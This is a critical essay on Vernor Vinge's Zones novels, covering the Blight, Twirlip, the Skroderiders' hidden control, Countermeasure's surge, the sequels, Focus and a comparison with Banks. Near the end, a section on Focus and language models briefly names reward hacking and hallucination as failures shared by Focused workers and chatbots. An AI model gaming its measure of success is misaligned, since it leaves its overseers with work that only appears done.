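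Sjandra Kei should have counted against the theory, because it was full of humans and the Blight hadn't taken it over. A believer could reply that these humans were sleeper agents who hadn't yet received their orders. That reply makes the theory almost impossible to test, because a sleeper agent behaves exactly like an innocent neighbour until the orders come.

Some of the accusers may also have wanted the theory to be true. The Aprahanti Hegemony, one of the posters Walton remembers, has the slogan "Death to Vermin". Its people are butterfly-like, with large round eyes and soft voices, and the reader first sees them bullying a shopkeeper. TV Tropes calls them fascists who seized on a flimsy pretext, and the theory was useful to them whether or not they believed it.

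The Blight needn't have done anything to bring this about, and Sandor treats the attack as a separate matter. The precaution against packets, sending a message down to the Middle Beyond and back, removes hidden programs. It would not stop the theory, which is ordinary text making a false claim that readers are ready to believe.

Survivors of Sjandra Kei later form their own fleet, and some of its ships sacrifice themselves to delay both the Blight's fleet and the fanatics. Their species supposedly served the Blight, but they help the *Out of Band II* reach Tines' World before the Blight does.

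### Twirlip of the Mists

Twirlip of the Mists, the correspondent who gets closest to the truth, appears to be some kind of cloud creature. Its connection to the Net is very poor, and its messages pass through several translation programs. The novel's translators work between particular pairs of languages, so a message between distant species has to go through a chain of them and gets worse at each step.

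Twirlip insists that "hexapodia is the key insight" (hexapodia means having six feet) and asks whether humans have six legs. They don't, so anyone on the Net who knows what a human looks like can ignore the question. Walton says that Twirlip "sounds demented but is always right".

Twirlip is right because the Blight does have a species of sleeper agents. They are the Skroderiders, Blueshell and Greenstalk's species, whose carts, or skrodes, have six wheels each. The Alliance for the Defense was right that the Blight had made a species to serve it, but wrongly accused humans. Twirlip had heard that accusation and noticed the one detail that would have corrected it.

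Nobody uses Twirlip's insight in time, for understandable reasons. Meadows puts the Net's traffic at hundreds of millions of messages a day, and its automation charges extra to "chronic theorizers", which would discourage posters like Twirlip. The reader of the novel sees about a dozen posts and may remember an odd one, but to Ravna it would be one strange message among an enormous number, most of which are nonsense.

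According to the matt.sh reviewer, Vinge wrote in his notes that everything Twirlip suggests is true. So the joke is also a fair clue, though almost nobody can use it on a first reading.

### The Skroderiders

A Skroderider without its skrode is almost an ordinary plant. It can't move around, talk or think at the speed of other species. The skrode does all this for it, and the design is so old that nobody remembers who made it. Riders are popular, useful and found in many parts of the Beyond.

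At Harmonious Repose, Ravna and Pham learn that the Blight can take control of any Skroderider. It designed the skrodes when it was last active, billions of years earlier, and hid a means of controlling their users in the design. According to TV Tropes, it also raised the Riders to intelligence in a way that kept them stable, so that they would neither die out nor become Powers. Most species in the Beyond eventually do one or the other, and the Net has a forum that tracks dying species. The Riders' long survival was therefore very odd, but everybody had got used to it.

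The skrodes were dangerous only when the Blight was awake, so a billion safe years had never tested them. That record must still have seemed an excellent reason to trust them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the risk of something that has never gone wrong in *n* years, puts the chance of a failure next year at 1/(*n* + 2), or about one in a billion after a billion safe years. But the rule assumes that next year will be like the others, so it doesn't account for the Blight waking.

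Inspecting a skrode wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Like the machines that Powers send down to the Bottom, it needs no great intelligence of its own. The Blight did the thinking in advance, so the skrode only has to respond to the right signal. Equipment from a superior mind is a peculiar hazard because its users can see that it works but may not be clever enough to find out everything it was built to do.

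The Blight uses the Riders to ambush the *Out of Band II* at Harmonious Repose, and it probably finds the ship through them. The matt.sh reviewer notes that the Blight's fleet later broadcasts Rider control signals at the ship, among other attempts to break in. The two Riders aboard give the Blight a way in, however carefully the crew handles network packets.

Greenstalk is the only Rider the novel shows being freed from this control, so she can describe it from the inside, which the outsiders on the Net can't. The Blight had taken over her skrode but not the plant riding in it, and she had been awake throughout, unable to stop what her body was doing. Once freed, she is silent with shock for a long time and then starts screaming. The characters wonder whether everyone in the conquered regions lives like this, but they can't infer that from her case. Other species have no skrode, so the Blight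 has to control them in some other way, which may or may not leave them conscious.

After Harmonious Repose, Pham no longer trusts the Riders, and the crew divides. His suspicion resembles the reasoning that destroyed Sjandra Kei, since he blames individuals for what their species might do. He has much better evidence than the Alliance had, because any Rider can be taken over. But a Rider the Blight hasn't reached is as loyal as before, and Blueshell later dies rescuing Jefri.

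Pham's complaint about hidden instructions also applies to him, because a Power rebuilt his body and filled his head with purposes he doesn't understand. If equipment from a superior mind is never safe, the crew should worry about Pham as much as about the Riders.

### What the Blight wants

Old One died without learning what the Blight was, and the survivors never learn for certain what it wants. The best evidence that it wants power is in the prologue, where the newborn expects to regain its "dominion of five billion years before" and to keep it this time. It then acts as a conqueror would, and Sandor sees no end to its physical expansion.

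Much of its behaviour also looks like fear. According to Sandor, the search for archives went far beyond the territory the Blight was conquering, and it ended as soon as the *Out of Band II* turned up, although the conquests continued. The Blight knew that something had destroyed it before. It may want the High Beyond for its own sake, or because a mind that controls everything is hard to kill. Both motives lead to the same actions as long as its old enemy exists.

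Fear explains the murder of Old One slightly better. Old One had been asking questions about the refugees from the High Lab, and the Blight couldn't be sure that a curious Power would stay neutral. TV Tropes calls the murder a needless mistake, and in hindsight it was, since Old One was about to leave the Blight alone and its death gave Pham the godshatter that helped destroy the Blight.

The novel gives plenty of evidence that the Blight is indifferent to lesser beings. It considered the researchers' escape plans beneath its notice, and it uses whole populations as equipment, neither of which requires hatred.

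The case for cruelty is weaker. The Known Net describes Class Two perversions as "explicitly malevolent", but the Blight isn't one, so the description may not apply. The Arbitration Arts warning describes the Blight reading the message with a broad smile, but this is only a grim joke. Greenstalk's suffering is the most serious evidence. The Blight may have left her conscious because controlling the skrode was enough and it had no reason to do anything about the plant. But it designed the whole species and could presumably have spared them this if it had cared to.

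The Blight may also not want anything in the way a person does. Sandor sees no sign of internal evolution in it and says that "in some ways it is less than a Power." Ordinary Powers change fast. TV Tropes estimates that the ten years or so in which a Power deals with the Beyond equal about a million years of human development, which may be why Powers lose interest. Sandor fears that the Blight will never lose interest, and that the result could be "a stable necrosis", a dead region of the galaxy where the Blight is the only conscious being.

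The Blight does change in the prologue, faster than anything else in the novel, but there it is recovering powers it once had. Its growth follows a recipe, and once the recipe is complete, it apparently stops developing and only gets bigger.

The Tines also use the word "perversion". A pack's mind changes as old members die and new ones join, and a pack that tries too hard to keep its old self may fall into perversion. Woodcarver has held on to her soul for six hundred years and is suffering for it. Vinge's reuse of the word seems deliberate, since the Blight is also trying to remain what it was five billion years ago, though the matt.sh reviewer wonders whether he simply got stuck on it.

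The same reviewer also tries out a reversed reading, in which Countermeasure is the real evil because it kills on an enormous scale, and the Blight only wants to make sure that nobody uses it again. He admits that this conflicts with the text. It also gets the order of events wrong, because the newborn Blight was already planning to regain its dominion before it discovered Countermeasure in the archive.

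Sandor suggests waiting to see what the fleet does when it reaches the *Out of Band II*'s destination. If it destroys the place immediately, something there was dangerous to the Blight. If it doesn't, the Blight may have been looking for something that would make it even more dangerous.

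## Countermeasure: stopping the Blight by moving the zones

Sandor is never tested, because the Blight's fleet doesn't reach Tines' World. When the *Out of Band II* arrives there, the refugee ship is inside a stone dome that Steel has built around it and packed with explosives. As the battle turns against him, Steel goes to blow it up, and his old master Flenser stops him. Flenser survives as a pack that combines two of his own members with those of a schoolteacher named Tyrathect, and according to SuperSummary her personality has been gaining control. Her influence is part of the reason the only known defence against the Blight survives.

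With the fleet still coming, Pham goes straight to the refugee ship. Ravna follows and finds him in the cargo hold. The growth from the hull has become a glowing structure of arcs and barbs, and part of it is deep in his chest. He isn't bleeding or resisting.

### Drawing the zones down

Countermeasure moves zone boundaries, but it did so badly until the godshatter began guiding it. Pham tells Ravna that the recent turbulence was the device "trying to act, but without coordination". That presumably includes the storm that nearly trapped the *Out of Band II* in the Slow Zone. If so, the crew was almost killed by the weapon they were on their way to collect.

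Pham begins with what he calls a reverse surge. He pushes the edge of the Slow Zone back towards the core, which suddenly puts Tines' World in something like the High Beyond, or perhaps even the Low Transcend, where conditions for thought are better. The power comes from the local sun, and the Tines are terrified when it fades almost to darkness in a clear sky.

This step lets Vinge follow his own rules. A machine from the Transcend can do only what nature allows at the Bottom, so Countermeasure can't act like a Power when it arrives. But it can change what nature allows, and once it has "bootstrapped to a decent Zone", as Pham puts it, it can do far more.

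Pham compares the retreat of the Slow Zone to the sea drawing away from a shore before a tsunami. The boundary will then surge back outward, past the fleet and beyond.

Pham isn't sure what causes the surge. He senses that something very far away has heard him, and he wonders whether Countermeasure has sent a signal or done something like an insect bite, which provokes a much larger reaction. The matt.sh reviewer also compares it to a slingshot, in which pulling the boundary down stores the energy that throws it back. Unlike a signal, a slingshot doesn't need anyone far away to respond. The light of one star seems like little energy for moving a boundary thousands of light-years, which favours an outside response. But nobody knows how much energy it takes to move a zone, so the argument isn't strong.

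### The speed on Ravna's wrist

Ravna follows all this on a wrist display that shows the speed of the Blight's fleet. The fleet had been almost two days away, but it is now traveling at 20 light-years an hour and is barely two hours away.

At that speed, the fleet covers 40 light-years in two hours. The same distance would have taken almost 48 hours before, so the fleet must have been covering a little over 0.8 light-years an hour, a reasonable speed near the Bottom, where the drive barely works. It is now about 24 times as fast. Vinge conveys how far the zones have moved using only a number on a display.

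The reading climbs to 25, then 30. Later Ravna warns Pham that he has five minutes, with the fleet still 30 light-years away. Covering that distance in five minutes means travelling at 360 light-years an hour, more than seven times the speed at which the *Out of Band II* left Relay and over 400 times the fleet's speed before Pham began.

The ship's speed had earlier shown how well its computers were working, and the same is true of the fleet. If each jump still covers a thousandth of a light-year, the fleet's computers were taking about four seconds to calculate one jump and are now calculating a hundred every second. Pham is making the pursuers smarter as well as faster, because he can't give Countermeasure a better zone to work in without giving them the same zone.

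When the surge passes, the ultradrive stops working. The fleet is still 30 light-years away, but a trip that would have taken five minutes now takes at least thirty years. The ships from Sjandra Kei had already destroyed every pursuer that carried a ramscoop, the engine for crossing the Slow Zone, so Ravna expects the rest to take thousands of years to drift past. The sequel suggests that they are a greater threat than she expects.

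### "Without ever a conscious thought"

As Pham dies, he feels Countermeasure fading away, "its task done without ever a conscious thought". It has never been a mind itself, though it has carried two, the ghosts of Arne and Sjana Olsndot.

If a cleverer plan had beaten the Blight, Vinge would have had to think of it, and readers would have had to believe that the Blight had missed it. Moving the zones doesn't require outthinking the Blight, which does work out what is happening. Pham laughs and says that the Blight knows, that this is what it feared all along, and that it is racing forward too late. As in the prologue, when it could only watch the frigate jump, the Blight understands a physical process that it can't reach in time.

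The surge also attacks the Blight's greatest weakness, its dependence on the Transcend. The Blight had got around the zones by thinking in the Transcend and conquering through agents below. Warships could destroy only those agents, but a Slow Zone that rises into the Transcend reaches the mind directing them. The Blight can't exist in the Slow Zone, while Ravna's brain works as well after the surge as before it because her species evolved there.

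A conscious Countermeasure would also have left the survivors to worry about a second superintelligence with its own purposes. Because the Countermeasure has no mind, it can stop when it has finished.

The countermeasure still involves minds above the human level. Fragments of one Power steer the device, and something Pham describes as "beyond the Powers" designed it. Pham says he has done "not much", though more than any Power, and that even Old One had only guessed. So something other than a human probably outwitted the Blight, long before the story begins.

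Crosby gave the humans more credit in the 1996 mailing-list discussion. Old One has to reconstruct Pham because it can't itself go down to activate Countermeasure, and Crosby concluded that the novel is more about the heroism of beings at every level than about the Powers. Crosby is half right, since the plan would have failed without the Olsndots, who carried the device, or Blueshell, or Tyrathect. But none of them understands what they are delivering and protecting.

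### The beach

In the prologue, the narrator wonders how to describe what is coming, and faces the same difficulty when Pham dies. The narrator says Pham's last minutes are beyond "any description that might be rendered in the Slowness", or even in the Beyond. That includes the novel's own description, because the novel places Earth, where it was written and is read, in the Slow Zone.

The passage is difficult at this point because the narrator can no longer follow Pham's thinking. Pham has been carrying pieces of a Power, his godshatter, in a brain and a region of space that couldn't run them properly. For a few minutes conditions in that region improve, the godshatter can think more freely, and he is as close to being a Power as he will ever be.

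The narrator openly falls back on "metaphor and simile", and needs a couple of attempts to get even these going. Pham stands with Old One on an enormous empty beach, where the grains of sand are planets and stars, and Ravna and the Tines are tiny creatures at their feet. The sea has drawn back, and thought can reach places that had been dark. On the horizon the water is building into a wall higher than any mountain, and Pham knows he won't survive it.

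Vinge suggests a superhuman mind in the prologue by saying how fast it is changing, and in the beach scene by changing the scale. The reader sees people as a Power might see them, small and underfoot, through the eyes of a man who loves one of them. The image is also an exact description of what is physically happening, a retreat followed by a wave. A reader quoted on Worlds Without End, who usually dislikes the endings of space operas, enjoyed this one and singled out its oceans, waves and tidal spaces.

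But the beach conveys only what Pham sees and how large he feels. Vinge doesn't show him thinking anything a human couldn't. Pham's realization that his memories of Canberra and the Qeng Ho are real is a very human one. He tries to tell Ravna but dies before he can speak. Countermeasure collapses into dark, dead matter fused with his body, and Ravna sits beside it for much of the afternoon.

### How far the surge reached

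Ravna asks Pham how high the surge will go, thinking of the civilisations above them. These include the Aprahanti and others who supported the massacre at Sjandra Kei, but also "trillions who lived in peace". Pham doesn't know, and it might be a thousand light-years or ten thousand. The ghosts inside Countermeasure thought the surge might break into the Transcend and seal the Blight in where it is.

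Whether the Countermeasure's surge was worth causing depends on how high it reached. Hal Finney, who worked through the figures in 1997, estimates that the Beyond is about 5,000 light-years deep. Ravna's instruments placed Tines' World between 1,000 and 30,000 light-years inside the new Slow Zone. At the low end of that range, the surge would have ruined a large part of the Beyond without reaching the Blight's mind in the Transcend.

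Ravna has lost the Net and never finds out whether the surge went high enough to stop the Blight, but she chooses to believe it did. The novel's last Net post gives the reader better evidence. In it, a group called the Society for Rational Investigation reports silence from its neighbours in one direction and from sites in the Transcend above them. Finney took this as confirmation that the surge had reached the Powers.

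Finney also used the post to estimate the width of the damaged region, since the Society seems to be right at its edge. His edition places the Society 5,700 light-years from Sjandra Kei in one chapter and 7,500 in another, in the direction opposite to the galaxy's rotation. Tines' World is about 1,500 light-years from Sjandra Kei in the same direction, so the Society is between 4,200 and 6,000 light-years from Tines' World. If the surge spread equally on both sides of Tines' World, the region is roughly 10,000 light-years across. Finney supposed that it also extends about 10,000 light-years outward, in which case it would cover a little over one per cent of the disc of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide.

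Finney then tried to check that the region was wide enough to contain the whole Blight. Messages from the High Beyond civilisations that the Blight attacked reach the ship in Triskweline, a common local language, with little or no translation, so he concluded that those civilisations were nearby. This argument is ingenious but weak, because a widely used language is better evidence of who talks to whom than of how far apart they live.

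The people who die are mostly those who depend on machines that no longer work. The matt.sh reviewer mentions artificial immune systems and planetary defences, and estimates that tens of thousands of worlds died at once, out of more than a million solar systems cut off. Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Fire Upon the Deep* puts the number killed in the billions, and other summaries put it in the trillions. Ravna's figure of trillions counts the people living above her, some of whom would have survived on worlds that could feed themselves without the automation.

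If the Slow Zone shrinks at the old rate of 710 metres a second, Tines' World will stay isolated for about 420 million years if it lies 1,000 light-years deep, and for nearly 13 billion if it lies 30,000 light-years deep. The boundary may fall back faster at first, as Finney suggested, but the narrator says the change is as permanent as Old Earth's place in the Slowness.

Finney compared the ending to burning down the village in order to save it. He quoted a Vinge character who considers the surge, later called "the Revenge", in some ways worse than the Blight. Lorrey recalled that people in "The Blabber" blame the surge on the Tines. Kara.Reviews concludes that the heroes' action was probably not moral but probably necessary.

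The best defence of the Countermeasure is that the trillions were in danger anyway, if Sandor was right that the Blight would never stop. This is more convincing for the High Beyond, which the Blight was already conquering, than for the Low Beyond, where it was weak. People there lost everything to stop a threat that might not have reached them for a long time. Finney hoped that the godshatter had tuned the surge to do no more harm than it had to. Pham's "I'm not sure" counts against that hope, since his guesses differ by a factor of ten. Nobody discusses the decision, and Pham has already begun by the time Ravna asks her question.

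### Who made the zones?

The characters have several theories about the zones. The zones may be natural, or they may protect intelligent gas clouds in the galactic core, the "Cloud People" whom Pham mentions at the end. They may also confine the Powers to the Transcend so that younger species can develop.

Finney objected to both in the 1997 thread. He argued that nobody could have evidence of minds in the core, since no probe would come back, and he didn't see how clouds could think where nothing else can. He also thought the zones were overkill if they exist to restrain the Powers. He would have extended the Beyond down to the core and spared most of the galaxy the hardships of the Slow Zone.

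Damien Sullivan, writing as The Low Golden Willow, replied that the Depths already stop human thought without stopping human metabolism. An artificial mechanism could therefore distinguish gas clouds from creatures like us. This also helps with Yudkowsky's point about the match, since a mechanism built for the purpose might distinguish thinking from other chemistry, which a natural law can't do. But the mechanism would have to watch every brain in the galaxy, which is at least as hard to believe as the law.

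Finney's own design is also flawed, because the Blight takes over the High Beyond in about a year and a galaxy that was all Beyond would leave people nowhere to hide. In an earlier message, Sullivan suggested that the whole galaxy would naturally be like the High Transcend, and that someone made the zones partly to deal with the Blight and partly to protect new civilisations. His theory explains the Slow Zone better than Finney allows.

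Walton's essay *A Finite Future* states as fact that superhuman intelligences divided the galaxy into zones. The novel is less definite, but Vinge apparently agreed with her. Carl Feynman, another contributor to the 1997 thread, had asked Vinge about this a few years earlier. According to Feynman, Vinge said that he had intended the zones to be artificial, made by something that is to the Powers as the Powers are to us, and that nothing in the book depends on this.

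Finney also guessed that an earlier Blight may have conquered nearly the whole galaxy, that somebody used Countermeasure to push the Slow Zone out almost everywhere, and that the boundary has been receding ever since. The problem he saw was that the boundary would have had to recede about 10,000 light-years, which at the current rate would take around five billion years, longer than anyone's records go back.

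The figure fits better than Finney thought. The archive and the Blight's lost dominion both date from about five billion years ago, and at 710 metres a second a boundary would move about 11,800 light-years in that time. The missing records are a weak objection, since a surge on that scale would have destroyed the civilisations that kept them. Pham makes the same point when he says nobody believes in such a surge because nobody is left to record it. Vinge may not have planned the match, but it makes the theory more attractive than Finney allowed.

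### A rescue from above

The matt.sh reviewer calls Countermeasure a "deus ex singularity device", and jokes that Pham is really signalling the author to fix the galaxy. The phrase plays on deus ex machina, the critics' term for an unprepared rescue, named after the god lowered by a crane to settle everything at the end of some ancient Greek plays. A reader on BookWyrm, in *Review of 'A Fire Upon The Deep' on 'Goodreads'*, found the ending ambiguous and the device "completely hand-wavy".

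Clute calls the device a McGuffin, an object that matters mainly because everyone is chasing it. He doesn't seem to mind, and he cheerfully tells new readers that Vinge will save the great galaxy he made up.

Vinge has already shown the reader nearly everything Countermeasure does. Zone boundaries move, and a storm has already caught the ship. Ravna has told Pham about the Gods' Doom, in which a surge killed Powers. The prologue mentions a poison that brought the Blight down long ago. In 1996, Crosby called Countermeasure a more serious "mystical" crutch than faster-than-light travel. Sullivan defended it, saying he saw no difference between the two. He also liked that Vinge's Powers have to use tools, as people do, instead of moving matter by thinking about it.

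This defence works well for what happens but poorly for how it happens. A reader can foresee that a surge might kill the Blight, but Pham learns to use the device offstage and explains it in a few lines while dying. Kara.Reviews takes a fair middle position, calling the resolution quick and "almost a deus ex machina", though neither easy nor free of consequences. Countermeasure strands the heroes, kills one of them and wrecks thousands of civilisations.

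Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that a genuine Power could deduce what Countermeasure was and where to find it "without even trying", which the Blight plainly can't. Vinge explains this failure by giving the Blight's mind blind spots, but whoever installed them must have been cleverer still. He avoids the difficulty of a superior mind by placing another one above it and keeping that one entirely offstage.

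## The later Zones novels and other writers' solutions

*A Deepness in the Sky* came out seven years after *A Fire Upon the Deep* and has no Powers or Blight. It takes place about thirty thousand years earlier, entirely in the Slow Zone, and none of its characters knows that the galaxy has zones. *The Children of the Sky* (2011) returns to Ravna and the refugee children on Tines' World ten years after the surge put them in the Slow Zone. Neither novel includes the superintelligences for which Vinge had invented the zones.

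### A history of failed dreams

In *Deepness*, two human fleets reach the OnOff star, which shines for about 35 years in every 250. Its one planet is home to the Spiders, who hibernate underground while the star is dark and have recently invented radio. The Qeng Ho, Pham Nuwen's people, have come to trade, while the Emergents, an authoritarian society recovering from a dark age, plan to take what they can. The Emergents attack, the fighting cripples both fleets, and the survivors must wait decades for the Spiders to develop industry that can help repair the ships. Pham is among them, using a false name and pretending to be a foolish old man.

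These people know the limits of the Slow Zone only through a long history of failed attempts. According to *So high so low so many things to know* (2011), they call true artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and faster-than-light travel the "Failed Dreams". In Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008), Jo Walton adds really good life extension to the list and says the dreams kept receding as people chased them.

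A law of nature against thinking machines would probably look like this to people living under it. Each project would fail for its own reasons, such as bugs or a lack of money, and the next team would expect to do better. After a few thousand years, most people would give up without knowing whether such machines were impossible or only very hard to build.

The same could happen without any zones. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software. Big automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and hardware stops improving even though no physical limit is near. By 2040, nerds in old people's homes are wondering why the Singularity never came. Vinge thought a Singularity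 was likelier, but the scenario makes the society in *Deepness* believable even to a reader who rejects the physics of the Zones.

The prequel may not need the zones. A commenter on Walton's 2008 essay pointed out that Vinge put Earth in the Slow Zone, so he must have thought that everything we know is compatible with the Singularity being impossible. He could have written stories in which it was impossible everywhere. *Deepness* is almost such a story, and a reader can enjoy it without having heard of the Beyond.

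But the zones change what the ending means. The Spiders' planet has an antigravity material that shouldn't exist, and the humans conclude that a great civilisation near the bright centre of the galaxy must once have made it. Pham plans to go and look for that civilisation. Readers of the first novel know that the centre is the Unthinking Depths and that everything he wants lies in the opposite direction. Walton thinks this turns a happy ending into a tragedy, and compares it to watching a man in a film board a train for the segregated South when he could have crossed the platform and gone to Montreal. Another commenter objects that Pham only announces a plan, and means to deal with the Emergents' home worlds first. That is true, but in the first novel, which is set later, his remains are found in a shipwreck.

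The limits also shape everyday work. Qeng Ho ships run on programs that people have been patching for thousands of years, and experts called programmer-archaeologists search the old layers for code they can reuse. The computer scientist Alex Groce, in a column on the novel, describes the young Pham proposing to rewrite all of it. His teachers reply that he and a thousand others as good as he is would need a century, or 100,000 years of work in total, and that the new code would be a mess in different ways.

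Groce connects this to "No Silver Bullet", an essay in which the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that no single invention would make programming ten times more productive within a decade. In Groce's reading, artificial intelligence is the only plausible exception, and Vinge's characters can't have it. But old code also helps Pham, who knows about secret entrances in an ancient sensor network that the Emergents don't know about. Much of the plot depends on these entrances. The Blight used the same trick against the frigate at the High Lab.

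### Focus

In the opening chapters of Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, the Qeng Ho can cross fifty light-years of space, but their apprentices still clean the filters under the ponds that grow the food. Machines can do most of this job, but not the "judgment calls that eluded the best automation" (republished as *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky*, Tor.com, 2023).

The Emergents use people to fill that gap. They infect their victims with the mindrot virus, which once caused a plague on the Emergents' home world. Technicians then use a machine like a medical scanner to make the virus release chemicals at chosen points in the brain, and the victim becomes obsessed with a single subject, a state the Emergents call Focus. Muir (1999), in *Vinge's Focus Virus*, a Usenet post from the month the novel came out, supposes that an ordinary person Focused on chess, who thinks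 about it all day and cares about nothing else, could soon challenge Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov.

Ezr Vinh, a young Qeng Ho trader, thinks such a thing can't exist. When the linguist Trixia Bonsol tells him that the Emergents talk like people who own slaves, he answers that "technical people don't make good slaves", because everything falls apart without their wholehearted cooperation. This is a good argument against slavery in an advanced society, but Focus makes the cooperation wholehearted. At the Emergents' banquet, their leader has just drunk a toast to "a greater focus in the future". Trixia has noticed that the paintings there are exact down to single threads of grass, and she says that normal, happy people didn't make them.

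The Qeng Ho officers have meanwhile mistaken the work of Focused people for the work of machines, and judged the Emergents' automation strange and possibly better than their own. The Spiders later take the Focused for AIs in revolt, as Walton notes in *A Finite Future*. The Spiders are in the middle of their own technological boom and haven't reached its limits, so they expect a spacefaring species to have thinking machines.

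Focus is much easier to write about than a Power, because a Focused mind is an ordinary mind with everything but its specialty removed. If an ordinary expert can concentrate for four hours a day and a Focused one for sixteen, the Focused expert gets four times as much done. That might be enough to win a war, but a novelist can imitate it by taking four times as long.

After the ambush Trixia becomes a Focused translator. The chapters about the Spiders, with their cosy houses and human-sounding names, turn out to owe their style to her and her colleagues, so the reader has been reading Focused work for much of the book. Fantasy Literature's review, *A Deepness in the Sky by Vernor Vinge*, finds the Spiders too human, which is a fair complaint, though Vinge explains why they seem that way. The reviewer was also disturbed that other characters treat the Focused, whom they call "zipheads", as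 disposable equipment while depending on their skill.

Pham is tempted to use Focus because he has wanted all his life to build an interstellar empire that would stop human civilisations from collapsing one after another, and Focused administrators might be able to run it. He gives up the empire after Ezr, who loves Trixia, confronts him and he has to face what Focus does to its victims. Groce describes the impossibility of AI in this world as "a sorrow" that leads Pham to consider "monstrous means". The zones protect ordinary people from superior minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but in *Deepness* the same limit gives people a reason to enslave one another, because they still want what the machines would have done.

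### Focus and language models

*LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge*, a LessWrong essay based on a 2026 rereading of the series, describes Focus as a technology for turning humans into large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Focused do data analysis, translation and programming, and someone else has to set their tasks. The essay says they also make similar mistakes, such as hallucinations (confident inventions) and reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing what it was supposed to measure). Emergent society usually Focuses people after they have finished a higher education, so the Focused, like the models, get broad training before being put to work.

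A reader of the essay remembered Vinge's AIs as more like agents, systems that take a series of actions to pursue their own goals, and asked what seemed so much like a language model. The author replied that people now build agents out of language models, and that the resemblance is mostly in the Slow Zone, because Vinge avoids saying what the Powers are up to. This is a good reply, but it narrows the claim, since the Focused aren't AIs in the novel and the reader was remembering the Powers and the Blight.

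The comparison between the Focused and language models fits the managers better than the workers. An Emergent manager has a tireless, brilliant, literal-minded worker and has to check whether the worker has done the job or become fixated on part of it. But a Focused translator knows only one subject, while a language model covers nearly every subject to some degree. The Focused also had lives and families before, and some can recover.

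The essay's author also suggests that the likeness tells us something about brains, and that language models may be doing roughly what part of the cortex does. A novel can't be evidence for that, since Vinge could have drawn on what he saw in offices and universities. One commenter on Walton's 2008 essay, who has attention deficit disorder, recognised a distorted version of his own life in Focus and thought the Emergent managers were a dig at the software business. Language models learn from what people write, so it would be odd if they didn't resemble people in some ways.

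Language models also make the novel look less accurate as a forecast. Walton lists automatic translation of natural languages among the things the Qeng Ho will never have, but computers on Earth can now do it. Vinge therefore set the limit on Slow Zone technology lower than Earth's has turned out to be.

### The children who lost their machines

Nobody in *Deepness* has ever had a thinking machine, but the children in *The Children of the Sky* grew up with them at the top of the Beyond. On Tines' World they have the *Out of Band II*, whose computers the LessWrong author compares to what people had in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. To the children, the ship's computers feel like a pocket calculator.

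Letson (2011), in *Russell Letson reviews Vernor Vinge*, describes how the young refugees in *The Children of the Sky* struggle with dumb objects that somebody has to operate and that may even break. The LessWrong author adds that they think only small children and idiots write programs by hand. They expect to tell a computer what they want and get it, as programmers who let an AI write all their code do today. When one of them falls ill, they are surprised that they can't get a cure the same way, because they have no idea how much work an experiment takes.

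The Tines notice that humans have trouble replacing their devices. In the opening chapter, which Tor.com published early as *Children of the Sky (Excerpt)* (2011), the exiled spymaster Vendacious tells the rich industrialist Tycoon that humans can't do the simplest arithmetic, stole their technology and can't re-create it when it wears out. This is propaganda from a convicted traitor, and Tycoon objects that humans are superb inventors, but the claim about re-creating the technology is close to the truth.

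Ravna wants to spend the colony's effort on industry and weapons because the Blight's fleet is still out there, about thirty light-years away. Vinge told Ottinger that nobody knows what became of the Blight's empire, and that Ravna believes an "encysted" form of the Blight is aboard the fleet. Many of the children would rather work on medicine, since without the treatments of the Beyond they will grow old and die.

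They also doubt her story, since they slept through the flight from the High Lab and have only her word for what happened. Some, whom Letson calls Deniers, can't believe that their parents were foolish enough to wake a monster. The most extreme think the fleet is coming to rescue them, and that Countermeasure, which wrecked so many civilisations, was the real evil. (The matt.sh reviewer's reversed reading of the first novel has supporters inside the second.)

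The Deniers are wrong, but the children can't easily prove it. A rescue fleet and a hostile fleet would both be heading for Tines' World, and they would look much the same from thirty light-years away. Waiting for the fleet to arrive would be a terrible way to find out, because it could destroy the whole solar system even with Slow Zone technology, as Letson notes. Preparing a defence is the better choice, even though the colony will have wasted some years if Ravna is wrong. That loss is more serious than it seems, because somebody's illness may become incurable during those years.

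With secret help from Vendacious, an older boy named Nevil Storherte uses this discontent to take over the ship's systems. The medical progress he promised doesn't come, because the ship is still in the same zone. Then the zone boundary moves, and for a few minutes Tines' World is back in the Beyond. The ship's sensors show the fleet closing to an estimated twenty light-years. Nevil's deputy sees this but Ravna doesn't, and at the end of the book she still thinks the fleet is thirty light-years away.

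The LessWrong author sympathises with the rebels, who want their thinking tools back whatever the risk. Someone who had grown up with AI and then lost it might well feel the same. He thinks the revolt is mostly about the computers, but Letson gives at least as much weight to the children's doubts about their parents, their fear of ageing and the plotters who exploit all of this. The children do depend on the computers, but that probably wouldn't have brought Ravna down without someone like Nevil.

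Publishers Weekly's review of *The Children of the Sky* called the book "a postsingularity novel in which the singularity has been destroyed." In it, Vinge returned to the older method of keeping superintelligence offstage. He left the fleet still on its way at the end and never published another Zones novel.

### Banks: Minds that make conversation

Broderick (2012) names Vinge, Iain M. Banks and Charles Stross among the writers whose Singularities usually begin with artificial intelligence, and compares whatever lies beyond the Singularity to the poet Rilke's beautiful and terrifying angels. The superintelligences of Banks, a Scottish novelist, are much friendlier. His Culture novels, which began in 1987, describe a rich, peaceful civilisation in which AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds and talk casually with everybody.

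In *Look to Windward* (2000), a soldier named Quilan comes to destroy the Mind that runs a ring-shaped world with billions of inhabitants. He wants revenge for a civil war that the Culture caused by meddling. During a concert, the Mind's avatar, a humanlike body it uses to talk to people, tells him it has known about the plot. It talks about the people it killed in a war long ago and its wish to die, and it offers to die with him.

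Vinge has no scene like this. Old One gets a few choking sentences through Pham, while Banks can give a superhuman mind a past, a conscience and a sense of humour. But the mind loses its strangeness, and a reader could mistake the avatar for a tired old veteran. Banks justifies this by making the conversation a tiny part of what the Mind is doing while it runs a world and talks to thousands of other people. Vinge uses a similar justification when a Power explains itself to a librarian.

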